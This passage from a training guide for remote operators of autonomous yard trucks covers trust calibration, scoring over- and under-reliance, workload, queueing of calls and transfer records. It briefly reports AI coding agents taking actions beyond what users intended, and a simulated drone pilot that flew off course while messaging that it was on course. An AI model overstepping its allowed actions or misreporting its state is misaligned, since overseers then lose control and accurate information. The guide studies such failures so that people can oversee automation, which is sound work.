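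An operator can't learn from experience alone whether a truck's reliability is above or below the break-even point. A truck that is right 99% of the time still has a 13% chance of making 200 manoeuvres in a row without an error. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 400 would take about 1,200 manoeuvres without an error. The yard or the manufacturer therefore has to supply error rates from the trucks' records, separately for each mode and situation.

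Whether a check is worthwhile depends as much on the operator's chance of catching an error as on the system's reliability. If operators glance at the picture so quickly that they catch only 5% of errors, checking a truck that is right 99% of the time saves £0.25 on average, which is less than the £1 the check costs. The yard should then improve the camera view, slow the truck down or add an automatic safeguard, rather than stop checking a truck that makes one error in 100.

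Lee and See describe a related idea from Moray, that operators who look at automation only occasionally may be sensibly balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of failure. Even a good monitoring policy lets a few errors through, so a missed failure is weak evidence of complacency. This trade-off leaves out the risk that an operator who checks will sometimes veto a correct manoeuvre. A yard also should not put a price on injuring someone to decide whether a check is worthwhile. It can require a check whenever a person may be near the truck and use the trade-off for damage and delay.

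Nobody can do this arithmetic in five seconds, so an instructor should do it beforehand and give operators a short list of rules, such as "check every docking in wet conditions" and "leave lane changes unchecked in dry daylight when nobody is nearby". Operators can then practise recognizing the situations on the list.

### Scoring a trainee's reliance

Suppose a trainee sees 100 manoeuvres, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

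| | Truck right | Truck wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee accepts | 81 | 6 | 87 |
| Trainee vetoes | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The trainee vetoed 9 of the 90 right manoeuvres, an under-reliance rate of 10%, and accepted 6 of the 10 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 60%. The overall acceptance rate of 87% hides this difference and looks reassuring because it is close to the 90% of manoeuvres that were right. A trainee who accepted 87 right manoeuvres and vetoed all ten wrong ones would have the same acceptance rate.

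The percentage of correct decisions is also misleading. This trainee made 85 correct decisions, while someone who accepted everything without looking would have made 90. Weighting the mistakes by their cost corrects this. If a wrong manoeuvre costs £500 and an unnecessary veto costs £20, this trainee's mistakes cost £3,180, while accepting everything would have cost £5,000.

Researchers who study AI agents also score the two kinds of mistake separately. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares ways of controlling what an agent may do. It measures how often the agent completed the actions its task required and how often the controls blocked actions that went too far.

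Ten wrong manoeuvres are too few for a reliable score. A trainee who misses six of ten could have a true miss rate from about 26% to 88%. For a trainee who misses 60 of 100, the range shrinks to roughly 50% to 70%, but a truck that errs once in 100 manoeuvres would need 10,000 manoeuvres to make 100 errors. The instructor therefore has to plant errors, and should tell trainees that the truck errs more often in the test than in the yard. Otherwise, they may expect the test's error rate at work.

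The instructor should also score each situation separately, since a trainee who misses 60% of errors overall may catch every one in the lanes and none at the docks. The instructor can also note whether the trainee opened the camera view before deciding. Trainees who missed an error because they didn't look need to learn when to check, while those who looked and still missed it need practice in what to look for. To test whether trainees adjust how much they rely on the truck, the instructor can change its reliability between sessions and provide a clue, such as rain on the camera.

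### The Johnson study of trust training

Few experiments have compared training in trust with other kinds of training. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) did so with 30 teams flying a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. Each team had two participants, a navigator who planned the route and a photographer. They believed their pilot was a computer program, but it was a member of the research team in another room who followed a script and communicated by text chat.

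Photographing a target required the navigator to tell the pilot about the target and its speed and altitude limits, the pilot and photographer to agree on settings, and the photographer to report whether the picture was good. Ten teams received each kind of training, which consisted of 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission.

- *Control training* covered the equipment, the roles and the basic exchange of information.
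- *Coordination training* also encouraged participants to share essential information. In the practice mission, the pilot set an example by sending or requesting information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60.
- *Calibration training* warned participants that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that they would have to be persistent with it. In practice, the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher told them to send the message again because it might be malfunctioning.

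Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. The first went normally, and each of the other four contained two failures. In what the researchers call autonomy failures, the pilot itself malfunctioned. It kept asking for information it already had, applied the wrong speed and altitude, or, in a simulated hijacking, flew towards an enemy location while sending messages that it was on course. In automation failures, the equipment malfunctioned, so that a screen lost its data, for example, or the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot. The teams had between five and a half and ten minutes to overcome each failure. The researchers left one mixed failure out of the analysis.

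They expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the pilot's failures. Neither prediction held.

| Measure | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | Better than control (*p* = 0.024) | No better than control |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No better than control | No better than control |
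| Speed and success in photographing targets | Better than control (*p* = 0.007) | No clear difference from control |
| Sharing information before teammates asked for it | More than control (*p* = 0.030) | No clear difference from control |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference from control | Higher than control (*p* = 0.002) |

Calibration training kept trust steadier. Teams that received it agreed that they trusted the pilot about as much after the fifth mission as after the first, despite the failures in between. But this result comes from one question, and a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no significant difference between the three kinds of training.

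Johnson and colleagues point out that only the pilot could fly the aircraft. When the pilot failed, participants could keep working with it or give up on the target, so trusting it less gave them no better option. Calibration might matter more in the yard, where an operator can veto a manoeuvre or take the wheel. The study may also have had too few teams to detect some effects, so it can't establish that calibration training is useless.

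Another problem with treating the steady ratings as a success is that the researchers did not calculate how much trust the pilot deserved at each point, so the ratings can't show whether trust was well calibrated. Participants may have expected failures and correctly seen no reason to change their opinion. Or they may have stopped responding to new evidence, which would be poor resolution. Steady trust would be a fault during the hijacking, when the team needed to stop believing the pilot's messages.

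Coordination training probably worked because it got teams used to supplying accurate information early, and a pilot that misunderstands needs that information. The training did not help when a broken link forced teams to send information by an unusual route, perhaps because they had practised only the usual one.

Trust is therefore a doubtful target for a course. A questionnaire can help an instructor understand why a trainee vetoes too much, but a change in the answers doesn't prove that decisions have improved. In the Army handoff study, trust ratings hardly changed even though the aviators' monitoring did. Lee and See cite Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who found that in one condition, people who scored as more complacent about automation on a questionnaire caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored as less complacent caught 18.7%. An instructor who tried to make the first group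 less trusting might have addressed the wrong problem. The course should aim to improve what trainees check, accept and veto, and measure that directly.

### Showing trainees where the system fails

Drivers in Beggiato and Krems's cruise control experiment forgot limits they had read about but never encountered, so trainees probably need to see failures happen. Several older experiments summarized by Lee and See suggest how to show failures to trainees.

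Failures damage trust less when people can predict them. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. Riley found that people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. This can be sensible, because someone who knows that a truck misjudges wet docks can still use it everywhere else. An instructor who stages a failure without explaining it leaves the trainee to choose between distrusting the whole truck and dismissing the failure as bad luck.

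Trainees can also learn that a system's reliability depends on the situation. Masalonis found that training led users of air traffic control aids whose reliability varied this way to trust them more appropriately. Wickens and colleagues found in an experiment that pilots divided their attention better between a display's predictions of aircraft movements and the raw data when they knew the predictions were only partly reliable. These two results are the closest to what the yard needs.

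The order in which people see automation succeed and fail has lasting effects on their trust. Fox and Boehm-Davis report that when automation started out unreliable, people continued to trust and use it less even after it improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then fell. But Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who expect perfection may abandon a system at its first mistake. A reasonable compromise is to tell trainees at the start where the system fails, let them watch it work normally, and then show it failing in those situations. Nobody seems to have tested this sequence in a training course.

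Failures should also appear while the trainee is busy with other tasks. People whose only job was to watch an automated system caught almost all its failures, but people with other tasks missed many more, and experienced pilots did no better. A trainee who spots every bad docking while watching one truck may therefore still miss some while watching six. In another experiment, people were better at detecting automation failures after they had controlled the task manually for ten minutes. The yard could apply this by occasionally having operators inspect every docking themselves for ten minutes.

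After a failure, trust may not recover when it should. An operator who has taken over can't see what the truck would have done, so they get no evidence that it has improved. A simulator could show the truck's intended path as a faint line while the trainee drives, so they can compare it with their own. Trainees also need some runs set after a repair, in which the right decision is to start relying on the truck again.

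To prepare operators for failures of equipment rather than judgement, the instructor may need to break the usual routine. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work on *perturbation training*, in which the instructor disrupts the way a team normally coordinates. This training helped all-human teams cope with new conditions, though Johnson and colleagues did not include it in their own experiment. In the yard, the instructor could cut the radio to the gate so that the operator has to find another way to learn whether a dock is clear.

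### Models of how trust changes

Instructors would like to know how long a failure affects operators' trust. Researchers do not fully understand how trust builds and changes during use, according to *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), a study of automated driving. But in a model that Lee and See describe, a fault affects trust most strongly at first, and the effect then fades. The underlying equations accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

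Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, allow trust to fall faster than it rises. In simplified form, their equation is

*next trust* = *a* × *present trust* + *b* × *performance*

with one pair of values for *a* and *b* when performance is below a threshold and another when it is at or above it. Separate settings stop trust from rising above its maximum or falling below its minimum.

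To illustrate the difference, suppose a trainee's trust in the truck is measured from 0 to 100 and starts at 80. A failure multiplies trust by 0.7, so it drops to 56. Each success multiplies trust by 0.95 and adds 4, so the first success raises it to 57.2. The trainee needs about 14 successes to regain half of the lost trust. If this trainee sees a failure in the last ten minutes of a course, they will start work with too little trust in the truck.

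The researchers collected data from 51 people who supervised simulated robots searching for survivors. They fitted the model to each person, to groups of similar people and to everyone together. They suggest that the group version could let a system monitor its supervisor's trust while asking few questions. The group version would also suit a trainer, since people may differ in how strongly they react to the same failure.

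The participants also chose how widely the robots spread out, which affected both the speed of the search and the chance of finding someone. A poor result could therefore reflect their choice as well as the robots' ability. Even with an accurate estimate of a person's trust, a trainer can't tell whether that trust is too high without also knowing how reliable the system is in the same situation.

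### What software agents' users show

The largest body of data on people raising and lowering a system's autonomy comes from AI coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. Many ask permission before each action. The user can approve requests one at a time or let the agent proceed without asking, so this is adaptable autonomy.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use the company's own agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping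 in when necessary.

Better calibration would produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible. Users who got poor results may have left before their 750th session, and those who stayed may have taken on harder tasks. The agent asks for approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people finding the setting they already wanted. An interruption also does not necessarily mean that the user caught an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most importantly, the figures do not separate right actions from wrong ones, so nobody can calculate over-reliance or under-reliance from them.

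People also raise permissions for reasons that have little to do with trust. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts. The sample is tiny, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a similar explanation for a larger set of cases. Among 290 reports of problems with agents and files, inadequate user review contributed to 105, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. Such users accept the risk because they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts a session. In 31 cases, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files, so even a careful user would have struggled to catch the error, and training would not have helped much.

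Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Whether that is too many depends on how many requests are harmful and whether users reject those. If one of 100 requests is harmful, a user who approves 97 may have rejected the harmful one and two harmless ones, or approved the harmful one and rejected three harmless ones. Over-reliance, measured as the share of harmful requests approved, is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

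Measuring over-reliance requires planting errors. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. It did not report how many safe commands the testers refused, so under-reliance remains unknown. Even so, the fall over a session is a reason not to assume that a human check always catches the same share of errors.

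Careful habits in one part of the work don't necessarily carry over to another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, so knowing about failures does not guarantee caution. But people who give agents more freedom may also see more problems, and a survey can't separate the two explanations.

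The developers' reported levels of autonomy varied more between people than between kinds of work. Many people may apply a general preference instead of judging each situation, although their projects and tools also differed. Similarly, if a yard's records showed that experienced operators used independent autonomy twice as much as new ones, the manager could not tell whether skill or habit explained the difference without testing both groups on manoeuvres already known to be right or wrong.

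## Managing workload as tasks move between person and machine

How much operators rely on the trucks also depends on how busy they are. *Workload* is the demand of the tasks relative to the operator's capacity at that moment, so a call from truck 3 that is trivial in a quiet hour can be too much at the end of a night shift. Overloaded operators answer late and skip checks, while underloaded operators lose track of what the trucks are doing, as people do after long monitoring. In a 2025 tutorial reported by Future Transport News, Siddartha Khastgir and Soyeon Kim of the University of Warwick named workload and vigilance among the main human problems of remote operation. They said research on how these problems interact, and on how the division of tasks affects performance, was still limited.

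### Why a transfer can add work

Handing a task to a truck takes work, because the operator has to check that the truck can take the task, select the mode and read the reply. Suppose that watching truck 2 in supervised autonomy takes nine seconds of every minute, and switching it to independent autonomy takes 18 seconds (the yard figures in this section are invented). The operator needs two minutes to make up the time spent switching, so in a 90-second busy spell the switch takes more time than it saves. Operators should learn to hand tasks over before a busy spell, for example when the gate reports five lorries on the way.

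The operator has less choice about when tasks come back. A truck hands back a task when it meets something difficult, which often makes the operator's other work harder too. Heavy rain may interfere with the sensors on several trucks while it blurs the camera images and slows the gate staff. The operator then has to notice each call, understand the scene and confirm which tasks are now theirs, as well as drive.

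Employers manage quiet periods and fatigue partly through shift lengths and breaks. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility reported shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company gave evidence that its schedule keeps people alert. A yard operator can also stay occupied during a quiet spell by switching one truck from independent to supervised autonomy and watching it for a while.

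### How software estimates workload

An adaptive system that responds to workload has to estimate it first. It can use three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the software measures | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task demand | The number and kind of tasks on the screen, with a weight for each | Two calls with the same weight can differ greatly in difficulty, and a tired operator gets the same score as a fresh one |
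| Behaviour | Slow answers, missed prompts, or a change in how often the operator uses the controls | An operator who touches nothing may be idle or may be studying a difficult picture |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate, breathing, pupil size, or blood oxygen at the front of the brain | The signals also change with movement, light, caffeine or a fright |

Combining the sources may cancel some of these errors. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, fuses physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's mental workload during the task. He also studies how people regulate their own effort. This regulation makes the estimate harder to interpret, because an operator may have a steady pulse and quick responses as a result of dropping part of the job, such as checking the docks.

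The software then compares its estimate with a threshold. Suppose the yard's software counts driving a truck as 70% of an operator's attention, watching one in supervised autonomy as 15%, and an open call as 15%. The operator is driving truck 5 and watching truck 2, which makes 85%. A call from truck 3 raises the total to 100%. Because this exceeds the 90% threshold, the software suggests switching truck 2 to independent autonomy, which would bring the total back to 85%.

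If 90% were the only threshold, the software would now offer truck 2 back, and could keep passing it back and forth while the call stayed open. A lower threshold for returning tasks, say 60%, prevents this. Operators need to know both thresholds, or they will expect to get truck 2 back as soon as they have answered the call.

Even a good detector gives many false alarms when overload is rare. Suppose operators are overloaded 5% of the time, and the detector flags 90% of overloaded minutes and 10% of the others. In 1,000 minutes, it flags 45 overloaded minutes and 95 ordinary ones, so about two flags in three are wrong. It also misses five overloaded minutes, so operators can't rely on it to detect when they need help.

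Operators need to practise refusing suggestions and reversing changes they have accepted. They also need to know how soon the software will repeat a refused suggestion and whether it can ever act without their approval. In the simulator that Paul and colleagues tested, pilots could refuse every recommendation, but the underlying system may take direct control when time is very short, and a pilot who has practised only with recommendations will expect to be able to refuse then too.

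In the yard, the instructor can freeze the simulator and ask trainees to rate their own workload and predict whether the software is about to suggest a change. Trainees can then compare their answers with the software's workload estimate to see which kinds of work it measures poorly. In some runs, the instructor should feed the software a false estimate, so that the right response is to refuse the change it suggests.

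The benefits of such systems are still uncertain. In the pilot study by Paul and colleagues, average workload on a 20-point scale was 14.4 without help, 13.4 with an autopilot that the pilot switched on, and 12.6 with the software's recommendations. Average performance was 64%, 81% and 89% respectively. However, the pilots flew much the same mission six times, and the flight with recommendations came last in each round of three, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

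### Who should start the change

Being able to change the level of autonomy seems to help operators. In 2019 experiments by Chiou and colleagues, operators who could switch levels navigated better than those limited to a single mode, such as manual driving. It is less clear whether the operator or the machine should do the switching.

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared autonomy changes started by the robot with changes started by the operator in a simulated office. Participants either drove a robot from a distance or monitored it while it drove itself, and did a second task at the same time. They worked more efficiently and had a lower workload when the robot started the changes, but had better situation awareness when they started the changes themselves. The study measured awareness only as participants perceived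 it, but the result fits the Army handoff study, in which aviators understood the situation better after voluntary handoffs.

Letting the machine switch autonomy levels doesn't always lower workload. In the five-run robot experiment by Chiou and colleagues, average workload was 31 out of 100 when only the operator could switch and 37.5 when the software could too, a difference that could be due to chance. Operators may have had to keep track of the software as well as the robot.

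A course can address the weakness of whichever arrangement the site uses. When trucks start the changes, operators can name their new tasks aloud, as they would after any forced transfer. When operators start the changes, they need practice in deciding early, before making the decision becomes a burden.

### How many trucks one operator can serve

*Fan-out* is an estimate of how many similar machines one person can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the usual formula:

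*fan-out* = (*neglect time* + *interaction time*) / *interaction time*

Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to the machine, and should include time to understand the scene. If a yard truck runs alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of help, the fan-out, or the number of such trucks one operator can manage, is 30 / 3 = 10.

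*FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone fleets, used measured times in this way to plan its experiment. In pilot trials, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, to take off after charging, get a new route, or be flown manually after a collision warning or loss of GPS. The researchers averaged the interaction times, giving more weight to more common kinds of interaction, and chose fleets of five, ten and 15 drones to vary the difficulty.

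Estimates of fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control at once, differ widely between tasks. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes work by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work with eight to twelve robots. A yard therefore has to measure its own times, with its own operators and screens.

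Training can raise fan-out by shortening the interaction. If practice with the cameras cut the interaction from three minutes to two, the yard's fan-out would rise from 10 to 14.5. But an operator with ten trucks at a fan-out of ten would be busy every minute of the shift, with no time to spare when two trucks needed attention at once. A safe number of trucks is therefore well below the fan-out.

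### How long calls wait

An operator's average workload can look low even when several alerts arrive at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from measurements on one robot that an operator shared by ten robots would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. According to the paper, such averages don't rule out many simultaneous alerts or long waits for a response.

A simple queue gives an idea of the waiting. Suppose calls reach one operator at random at an average rate *λ*, the operator answers them in order, and each takes an average time *S*, with many short calls and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The operator is busy for a share *ρ* = *λS* of the time, and the mean wait before the operator starts on a call is

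*wait* = *ρS* / (1 − *ρ*)

The yard's six trucks each need three minutes of help every 30 minutes, so they make 12 calls an hour. The operator is busy 12 × 3 / 60 = 60% of the time, and the mean wait is 0.6 × 3 / 0.4 = 4.5 minutes. With nine trucks and 18 calls an hour, the mean wait is 27 minutes.

| Calls an hour | Share of time the operator is busy | Mean wait | Share of time at least one truck is waiting |
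|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 4.5 minutes | 36% |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes | 56% |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 81% |

A 50% increase in calls makes the wait six times as long. Even at 12 calls an hour, six in ten arrive while the operator is dealing with another truck. Overlapping requests are therefore routine, and a course that presents calls one at a time leaves out most of the job.

The formula overestimates waits in a small yard because it assumes a constant call rate, whereas stopped trucks make no new calls. At 18 calls an hour, it gives an average of nine trucks waiting for or receiving help, which is the whole fleet. If the call rate falls as trucks stop, the mean wait would be about two minutes with six trucks and five minutes with nine. With six trucks, at least one would still be waiting about 27% of the time. The formula suits a large fleet better because a few stopped vehicles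 hardly change the number of calls.

### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. According to its *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026), about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. That is far fewer staff than one operator per car, which Future Transport News reported in 2025 as the general belief.

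Waymo's letter to Senator Markey of the same date describes how the assistants answer questions from the cars without driving or monitoring them. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question, and software assigns it to an available assistant certified for that kind of request. The work ranges from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An exchange typically lasts seconds, after which the assistant returns to the pool. A senior team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing.

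A Waymo car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for advice, and it can reject the advice. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. The yard's trucks can't do this, so a yard manager can't use 43 vehicles as a target. That figure also includes any vehicles that are parked or charging.

The figure doesn't measure the assistants' workload either, because that depends on how many requests they get and how long each one takes. If 70 assistants were busy 60% of the time, they could answer 7,560 requests an hour at 20 seconds each (about 2.5 per vehicle), or 1,260 at two minutes each (about 0.4 per vehicle). Waymo withheld the actual request rate as confidential. The report on the inquiry, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey), states that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

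### When every vehicle calls at once

The queue formula treats calls as independent, but a shared cause can make many vehicles call at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, which added to the congestion.

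The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 of the self-driving cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

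Answering calls in the order they arrive can also be wrong in a traffic jam. A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars might have to move first. An assistant who sees only one car at a time can't work out which ones.

To handle the surge, Waymo suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It has since given the cars more information about power cuts so that they can act more decisively. It also told city supervisors that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems. Faster assistants would have helped a little, but training can't prepare a team to absorb a surge of that size.

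The formula also leaves out changes in the operator's speed during the day. Operators slow down after hours of work, lose time when switching between trucks, and have trucks to watch between calls. The calls also change as the software improves. Motional told the senator that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. If software takes over the easy requests first, people may get fewer but longer calls.

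### Deciding what to give up

Operators need to learn which tasks to give up first before they get busy, because working this out under pressure adds to their workload. They can decide the order by asking what would happen if nobody did each task for the next minute. In the yard, paperwork and routine radio calls can wait, and so can a truck that has stopped out of the way. An operator who is manually driving a moving truck by remote control can't stop attending to it for even a few seconds.

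| Situation | What the operator does | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Five lorries are due soon and the lanes are dry | Switches supervised trucks to independent autonomy now | Waiting until the calls begin |
| Truck 3 calls from a side lane while the operator is driving truck 5 | Brings truck 5 to a safe stop, or finishes the manoeuvre, before answering | Looking at truck 3's picture while truck 5 is moving |
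| Truck 2 is waiting by a dock when truck 4 stops across the gate road | Answers truck 4 first | Answering in order of arrival |
| Truck 1 is about to enter a wet dock and the operator has no time to watch | Orders a safe stop outside the dock | Choosing independent autonomy to save time |
| Two trucks are waiting for an answer | Calls a colleague | Waiting until there is no time to explain |
| The operator can't say what each moving truck is doing | Stops them all clear of the gate road and restarts them one at a time | Trying to catch up while they move |
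| Nothing has happened for half an hour | Switches one truck to supervised autonomy | Filling the time with something unrelated |

No one has tested these rules, and a yard would have to adjust them to its own layout. The wet dock is probably the hardest case for a trainee, because a busy operator wants to raise the level of autonomy even though the truck is unreliable there. Raising the level is a good way to save attention only where the truck is reliable. Elsewhere, the operator should stop the truck or, if there is time, choose a lower level and watch or steer.

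Calling a colleague early helps a great deal. In the simple queue with 18 calls an hour, a second operator who shares the calls cuts the mean wait from 27 minutes to about 46 seconds. The colleague should take over whole trucks where possible, because splitting one truck's tasks between two people makes confusion more likely. A safe stop only postpones work, because each stopped truck must be restarted. The operator should therefore stop only as many trucks as necessary, unless they have lost track of the overall situation.

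An overloaded operator is also a poor judge of their own overload. The rule about two waiting trucks avoids this problem because anyone can count the trucks, so a supervisor can apply it. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its assistants are in real time. When necessary, it reduces their workload by making fewer robotaxis available, bringing in more assistants or moving sessions to another centre, so assistants don't have to admit that they are struggling.

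### Practising with several calls

There is little direct evidence on how to train operators to manage their workload as tasks move between them and the machine. Chiou and colleagues gave their robot operators a second task, in which they had 30 seconds to say whether pairs of pictured objects were identical, and told them to prioritize it over driving. The mixed-control group averaged 6.6 correct answers when tested beforehand without the robot, and 8.5 in the fifth run, when they were also responsible for the robot. The group in which only the operator could switch the level of autonomy stayed at about nine. The researchers suggest that the mixed-control group learned to rely on the software to manage the robot. But that group started lower and had more room to improve, and all the participants knew that the second task was coming.

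Studies of people operating several machines often include even less detail about training. Chiou and colleagues note that a study by Valero-Gomez and colleagues compared two kinds of adjustable autonomy with multiple robots but did not describe the training. They also describe work by Poncela and colleagues on shared control of a single robot, in which people who began with simple tasks were more efficient at the harder ones that followed. This provides some support for starting with one truck and adding others gradually.

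In the yard, the instructor could begin with two calls 30 seconds apart, then add a third while the trainee is driving. In later runs, the last truck to call should be blocking the others, or the colleague should be unavailable. One run should imitate the San Francisco power cut. The yard's positioning signal fails, all six trucks call within a minute, and the trainee should keep the trucks stopped and get help before answering any calls. Trainees shouldn't know which kind of run is coming.

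The score should reflect how long the most urgent truck waited and whether the trainee's answer was right. Counting calls answered would reward trainees for choosing easy ones. Speed still matters, because at 18 calls an hour, cutting the average call from 3 minutes to 2.5 reduces the mean wait from 27 minutes to 7.5. But if the faster operator gets one answer in five wrong and the truck has to call again, the mean wait rises to 37.5 minutes. Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time, and trains them partly on recordings of real events.

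Chiou and colleagues suggest monitoring performance during training until it becomes steady, rather than fixing the hours in advance. For the yard, that means repeating the mixed runs until waits and errors stop falling, then adding another truck. If a trainee's results are steady with four trucks but errors climb with five, the yard should give that trainee four.

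## Recording transfers and knowing who is responsible

During a busy shift, an operator may exchange tasks with six trucks and a colleague dozens of times, and will remember few of the exchanges accurately. If a truck hits something, a manager or a court will want to know who had each task, from when, and why it was transferred. That information has to come from the *transfer record*, which combines the machine's log with the operator's own entry. To write a useful entry, operators need to know which kind of responsibility they are describing.

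### Driving, supervising and being answerable

Operators often fail to distinguish between who is performing a task, who must supervise it, and who is legally answerable for the result. Suppose truck 3, in independent autonomy, calls at 14:32:07 because a pallet is blocking its lane (the yard figures in this section are invented). Under yard rules, the operator must supervise a truck from the moment it calls. Under its contract with the yard, the manufacturer remains answerable for the driving until five seconds after an operator takes over, because the operator inherits the truck's speed and position.

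| Time | Event | Who steers | Who must supervise | Who answers for the steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 14:32:07 | The truck drives in independent autonomy | The truck | Nobody | The manufacturer |
| 14:32:07 | The truck calls | The truck | The operator | The manufacturer |
| 14:32:19 | The software registers that the operator has accepted | The operator | The operator, who watches for what obstacle braking may miss | The manufacturer |
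| 14:32:24 | The five seconds end | The operator | The operator | The operator's employer |

Operators will be slow to answer a call to take over if they think the truck isn't their problem while they aren't driving. They also have a reason to leave things out of the record if they think that accepting control makes everything their fault.

The contract settles only which company pays for damage. The law determines whether an injured worker can sue or a prosecutor can charge the operator, and it can hold several people and companies responsible at once.

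An operator's legal role can change without them leaving their seat. *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft of rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), treats remote drivers and remote assistants as separate roles. If the yard followed these definitions, an operator would be a remote assistant when suggesting a path around the pallet and a remote driver when steering around it.

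### What to write down

The machine should record times, modes and tasks automatically, because people are bad at noting them while driving. Once the truck is stable or stopped, the operator adds what the machine can't record. A good record of the transfer looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and clock | Call at 14:32:07, control passed at 14:32:19, both by truck 3's clock |
| Modes before and after | Independent autonomy, then assisted driving |
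| Who or what started it | Truck 3 called, and the operator at desk 1 accepted |
| Reason | A pallet across the lane by dock 4, with no room for the truck to plan a way round |
| Warning given | Tone and flashing tile, 20 seconds before an automatic stop |
| Acknowledgement | Operator opened the live picture at 14:32:13 and accepted six seconds later |
| Tasks transferred | Steering and choice of speed to the operator, with obstacle braking still done by the truck |
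| Open hazards | A worker on foot behind the trailer at dock 4, and truck 5 in a safe stop in the side lane |
| Outcome | Truck braked for the worker at 14:32:20 without contact. Operator passed the pallet and selected supervised autonomy at 14:33:10. Pallet still in the lane, gate informed |

A bad entry for the same transfer would be "14:30, truck 3 stopped, took over, no problems." The time is off by two minutes, and it's unclear which clock it came from. "Stopped" is wrong because the truck only slowed down. "Took over" leaves it unclear whether the operator also took over obstacle braking. "No problems" is the worst part because it omits the worker and the braking, and the next operator won't know that the pallet is still there.

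Operators who use the fixed exchange to hand over control will already have said several of these items aloud. Including the open hazards still takes deliberate effort, because nothing on the screen prompts for them.

### A disagreement of four seconds

Suppose the operator also writes, "I took the steering at 14:32:23, after the truck had braked for the worker." According to the truck's log, the operator received the steering at 14:32:19, and the truck braked a second later. A hasty investigator might decide that the operator was in control when the truck braked and is now trying to avoid blame.

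The investigator should first ask which clock each time came from. The operator read the desk clock, and the log uses the truck's. To compare them, the desk sends the truck a test message and notes when it sent the message and when the reply arrived. The truck replies at once with its own time. If the message takes equally long in each direction, then

*desk clock's lead* = (*time sent* + *time reply received*) / 2 − *truck's time*

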